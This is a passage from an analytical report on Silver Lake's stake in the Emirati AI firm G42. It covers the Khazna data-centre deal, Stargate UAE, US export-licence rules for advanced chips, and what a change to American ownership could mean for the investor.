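The less flattering reading is that Silver Lake gave G42 money and standing without asking for anything on China. This fits the public record better, mainly because it needs less evidence to support it. G42 got the investment and the endorsement, kept its Chinese partners, and changed course when US officials threatened its access to American technology. No conditions are publicly known, but Silver Lake may have negotiated limits on Chinese dealings in a private shareholder agreement. There is also no evidence that its $800 million paid for G42's Chinese investments, and G42 had other sources of money.

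Silver Lake's investment may have reassured G42's other American partners, since a large American technology investor had presumably checked the company before buying, but none of them has publicly said so. Andrew Feldman, the chief executive of Cerebras, told Mazzetti and Wong that US officials had never raised their concerns about G42 with him, which shows how little some partners knew in 2023.

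Neither Silver Lake nor Durban is known to have commented publicly on G42's Chinese ties or acted on them. The closest connection is a $10 billion technology fund that Durban publicly backed as a G42 director in August 2022. It appears to be the fund later called 42XFund, which bought the ByteDance shares, although The Wire China dates 42XFund to 2023. If so, Durban backed the fund before it bought the shares, but that does not mean he approved the purchase or knew about it in advance. He may also have objected to Chinese investments in private.

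## The stake since 2024 and the question of American ownership

Silver Lake still lists G42 as a current investment on its website, and neither company has announced a sale of the stake or a further purchase. In September 2026, Bloomberg named Silver Lake, Mubadala and Microsoft among G42's existing investors, according to Al Bayan's Arabic summary, *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026).

Nobody has published a value for Silver Lake's stake. Microsoft's 2024 investment doesn't provide a way to estimate it, because Microsoft's percentage is also undisclosed. If G42 issued new shares to Microsoft, Silver Lake's percentage fell a little unless it bought more at the same time.

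The best recent evidence concerns one subsidiary, Khazna Data Centers. Silver Lake bought shares in it directly in 2025.

### The Khazna transaction

Khazna started in 2012 and built three data centres in the UAE, according to S&P Global's *Khazna set to build out the largest AI-ready hyperscale facility in UAE* (2025). In October 2021 G42 arranged to combine it with the data centres of e&, the Emirati telecoms group formerly called Etisalat. In 2022 e& contributed its UAE data centres and received 40% of the enlarged Khazna, leaving G42 with 60%.

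In February 2025 e& agreed to sell its 40% stake in Khazna for AED 8 billion, or $2.2 billion (Kumar, 2025, *UAE telco e& earns $1bn from Khazna stake sale*). That price valued all of Khazna's shares at about $5.5 billion, not counting any debts that a buyer of the whole business would also have taken on. An outsider might have had to pay more per share for a majority, because G42 already controlled Khazna and had no need to pay extra for control.

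The telecoms group expected a gain of AED 5.1 billion before tax and a federal royalty. It must therefore have valued the stake at about AED 2.9 billion in its books and sold it for more than two and a half times that.

On 26 March 2025, Khazna announced Silver Lake and MGX as new minority shareholders, with G42 keeping its majority (Khazna, 2025). Sheikh Tahnoon chairs G42 and MGX but not Silver Lake.

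It is unclear whether Silver Lake and MGX together bought all of the 40% of Khazna that e& sold. The companies did not disclose the size of either stake, EnterpriseAM noted. The stock-exchange disclosure that Reddy reported describes a deal between e&, G42 and Khazna's holding company. Data Center Dynamics reported that G42 bought the e& holding, and Paul Hastings, the law firm that advised G42, listed the two new investments separately from the sale. G42 may have kept some of the 40%, or Khazna may have issued new shares to pay for construction. Since G42 kept more than half of Khazna, Silver Lake and MGX together own less than half, worth under $2.75 billion at the price e& received.

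Silver Lake now has an interest in Khazna both directly and through G42. If it owns 8% of G42, the low end of the rough estimate from the Mubadala swap, and G42 still owns 60% of Khazna, its indirect interest would be 4.8%, worth about $260 million at the 2025 price. That figure excludes its direct stake.

G42's own 60% would be worth $3.3 billion, more than a third of the $8.7 billion implied for all of G42 in late 2020. But there is no published valuation of G42's other businesses or its debts.

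### The AI campus and Stargate UAE

Two months after Silver Lake bought into Khazna, the US and UAE governments agreed on a technology partnership. It included a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

G42 is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, through Khazna, and OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate it. The project is a large expansion for Khazna, whose total capacity was 40 megawatts in 2020 and just over 300 megawatts at the end of 2023, according to MEED. In January 2026 Peng Xiao said the first chip deliveries would bring 200 megawatts of Stargate online.

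Khazna mainly rents out space for other companies' computers, so Silver Lake's shares in it are largely a claim on rent. Silver Lake's G42 shares also give it part of the computing business, including Core42, G42's cloud subsidiary. Silver Lake's share of Stargate can't be calculated because it is unclear how ownership of the campus is divided among Khazna, G42 and any other partners.

The rent depends on finding tenants. In September 2025, a person with direct knowledge of the talks told Semafor that Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI were discussing space on the campus (*Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia*, 2025). Google and Microsoft were the furthest along, but none of the five had signed.

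There is a physical risk too. Iran has threatened the Stargate site, which TNW describes as a $30 billion project.

### Permission to buy American chips

The campus is of little use without advanced chips. Under the May 2025 plan, the UAE would get up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. American companies operating there would get 400,000 and G42 100,000, according to Middle East Eye.

G42's share of the chips took longer to arrive. In October 2025, Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) noted reports that the Trump administration had left G42 out of its first chip approvals. A G42 spokesperson argued that the company could safely house and own the chips. In November, the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, about a third of the planned annual amount.

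By February 2026 G42 had also agreed to build a monitoring system for its computing clusters. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who vouched for G42's break with China, told Congress that the system would let American policymakers check for access that violated US export rules.

BIS then went much further. In a rule that took effect on 10 July 2026, published as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, it moved the UAE into a favoured group of countries for export purposes. That did not free the whole country to buy advanced chips. BIS kept the licence requirement for the UAE and exempted a list of approved recipients:

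| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without an export licence? | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | 6 April 2027 |
| Eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, and their subsidiaries | Yes | None |
| MGX | No, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | Not applicable |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | No, unless BIS approves them | Not applicable |

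This was much better for G42 than the November authorisation. BIS set no public limit on quantity, as Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) pointed out.

Khazna is not on the list. BIS extended the American companies' approval to their subsidiaries, but for G42 it named only Core42 and G42 Cloud Technology. The omission could matter if Khazna wanted to buy chips for itself, but it may make little practical difference if Khazna only houses chips that approved companies own and use.

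The approval is also open to political attack. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called the decision "corrupt". She pointed out that entities linked to Sheikh Tahnoon had bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, four days before Donald Trump's inauguration. When Democrats raised the purchase at the February hearing, Helberg denied that the UAE had gained technology through it that the country could not otherwise have had. He said the United States wanted to export AI chips anyway.

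### What it means to "become U.S. companies"

G42 and Core42 have 270 days of licence-free access. Their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS issues a further notice. BIS wrote in the explanation preceding the legal text that if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply for authorisation to keep their approved status.

BIS did not define the phrase, as Morgan Lewis observed. It could refer to where a company is incorporated or headquartered, who owns most of its shares, or who controls it. Another law firm, Morrison Foerster, paraphrased it as becoming "U.S.-headquartered" in *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*. BIS used that term for the eight American companies on the same list, which gives this reading some support. But it is odd that BIS chose different words if it meant exactly the same thing.

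The phrase also appears only in the explanation. The legal text gives an expiry date and allows for further notice, but it provides no automatic extension for a company that becomes American. G42 would be unwise to restructure without first getting BIS to agree that the new structure qualified.

G42 can also keep the access without becoming American by asking BIS for a fresh approval. The commerce secretary, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser, would then have 30 days to decide. BIS has said it will consider national security, foreign policy and the applicant's record of compliance, but Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) notes that it has not specified what an application should contain. Without approval, G42 would again need licences, which is a slower and less certain process but not a ban.

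G42 would still face some restrictions under American ownership. BIS said in July that approved recipients still had to obey its controls on how buyers use chips. On 19 November 2026 it added a worldwide licence requirement for chips going to data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An American-owned G42 would have to take that requirement into account before renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers.

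### The talks about selling shares

Within days of the July rule, the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026).

Bloomberg published two more reports in the first week of September. It first reported that G42 had held exploratory talks about raising billions of dollars from outside investors. Two days later, it reported that G42 executives had discussed selling a majority stake to American companies, partly to protect G42's access to chips after April 2027, and were also considering a new entity in the United States. Bloomberg attributed the account of a majority sale to unnamed people familiar with the matter and said G42 had made no final decisions.

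A G42 representative told Bloomberg that the company was focused on its long-term growth strategy and did not comment on confidential discussions or potential transactions.

Raising capital and becoming American-owned are overlapping aims, but G42 could do either without the other. It could raise billions from Gulf investors and remain Emirati, or its current owners could sell to Americans and keep the proceeds, with no new money going to the campus. A commentator quoted in Fortune's *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (2026) combined the two aims, arguing that G42 would keep its access through outside capital and a possible American majority. Valecha (2026) said more cautiously in *AI giants Humain and G42 look to raise outside capital* that the plans were at an early stage.

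By early December 2026, G42 had not announced a majority sale, a fundraising or a new American parent. It had about four months left before the approval expired.

### Why Silver Lake's stake is not enough

Silver Lake and Microsoft were already shareholders when BIS wrote the July rule, which gave G42 a deadline for becoming a US company. This suggests that their stakes had not already made it one.

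They are also very unlikely to own a majority between them. They paid about $2.3 billion in total, using the press figure for Silver Lake's investment. That would have bought half of G42 only if the company had been worth $4.6 billion, a little over half of what Mubadala's accounts implied in 2020.

Even an American majority might not be enough if it were spread among several investors. If five American firms each owned 11% of G42, Americans would own 55%, but G42 would have no American parent company and could still have its headquarters and management in Abu Dhabi. A single American company with 51% would have a stronger case, particularly if BIS looks at where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, as it did in the November rule when it exempted some American-owned buyers in five other countries.

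### What a change of control could mean for Silver Lake

No published report describes Silver Lake's part in the talks. The reasoning below is based on the structure of such deals and again assumes, for illustration, that Silver Lake owns 8% of G42.

A majority sale would be a natural opportunity for Silver Lake to sell, since it is a private-equity firm that has held its shares for more than five years. Its contract may also entitle it to sell on the same terms as larger shareholders. But selling its shares to another American investor would not raise the total American percentage, because Silver Lake is already American. For G42 to become majority American-owned, most of the shares would have to come from Sheikh Tahnoon, Mubadala or other non-American holders, unless G42 issued new ones.

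Issuing new shares would dilute Silver Lake's stake. If an American buyer acquired 51% entirely through new shares, the existing owners would hold 49% of the enlarged company, and Silver Lake's 8% would fall to about 3.9%. Gaining control this way would be very expensive because the buyer would have to put in slightly more than G42 was worth beforehand, or about $9 billion at the 2020 valuation. A mixture of new and existing shares seems more likely if G42 wants both money for construction and an American majority.

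Silver Lake could also increase its stake, probably as one of several buyers. Its sixth flagship fund planned initial investments of no more than $1.25 billion each, far less than a majority of G42 would cost at any plausible valuation. Teaming up with an Emirati partner, as it did at Altera, would not help G42 reach an American majority.

A new American parent company might change the least for Silver Lake. If every shareholder exchanged G42 shares for the same percentage of the parent, Silver Lake would still own 8%, and Sheikh Tahnoon and Mubadala would keep their percentages too. G42 would then be relying on BIS to treat an American headquarters or place of incorporation as sufficient. If the new company instead held only the business that buys chips, Silver Lake's share would depend on how much of that company G42 kept and whether Silver Lake invested in it directly.
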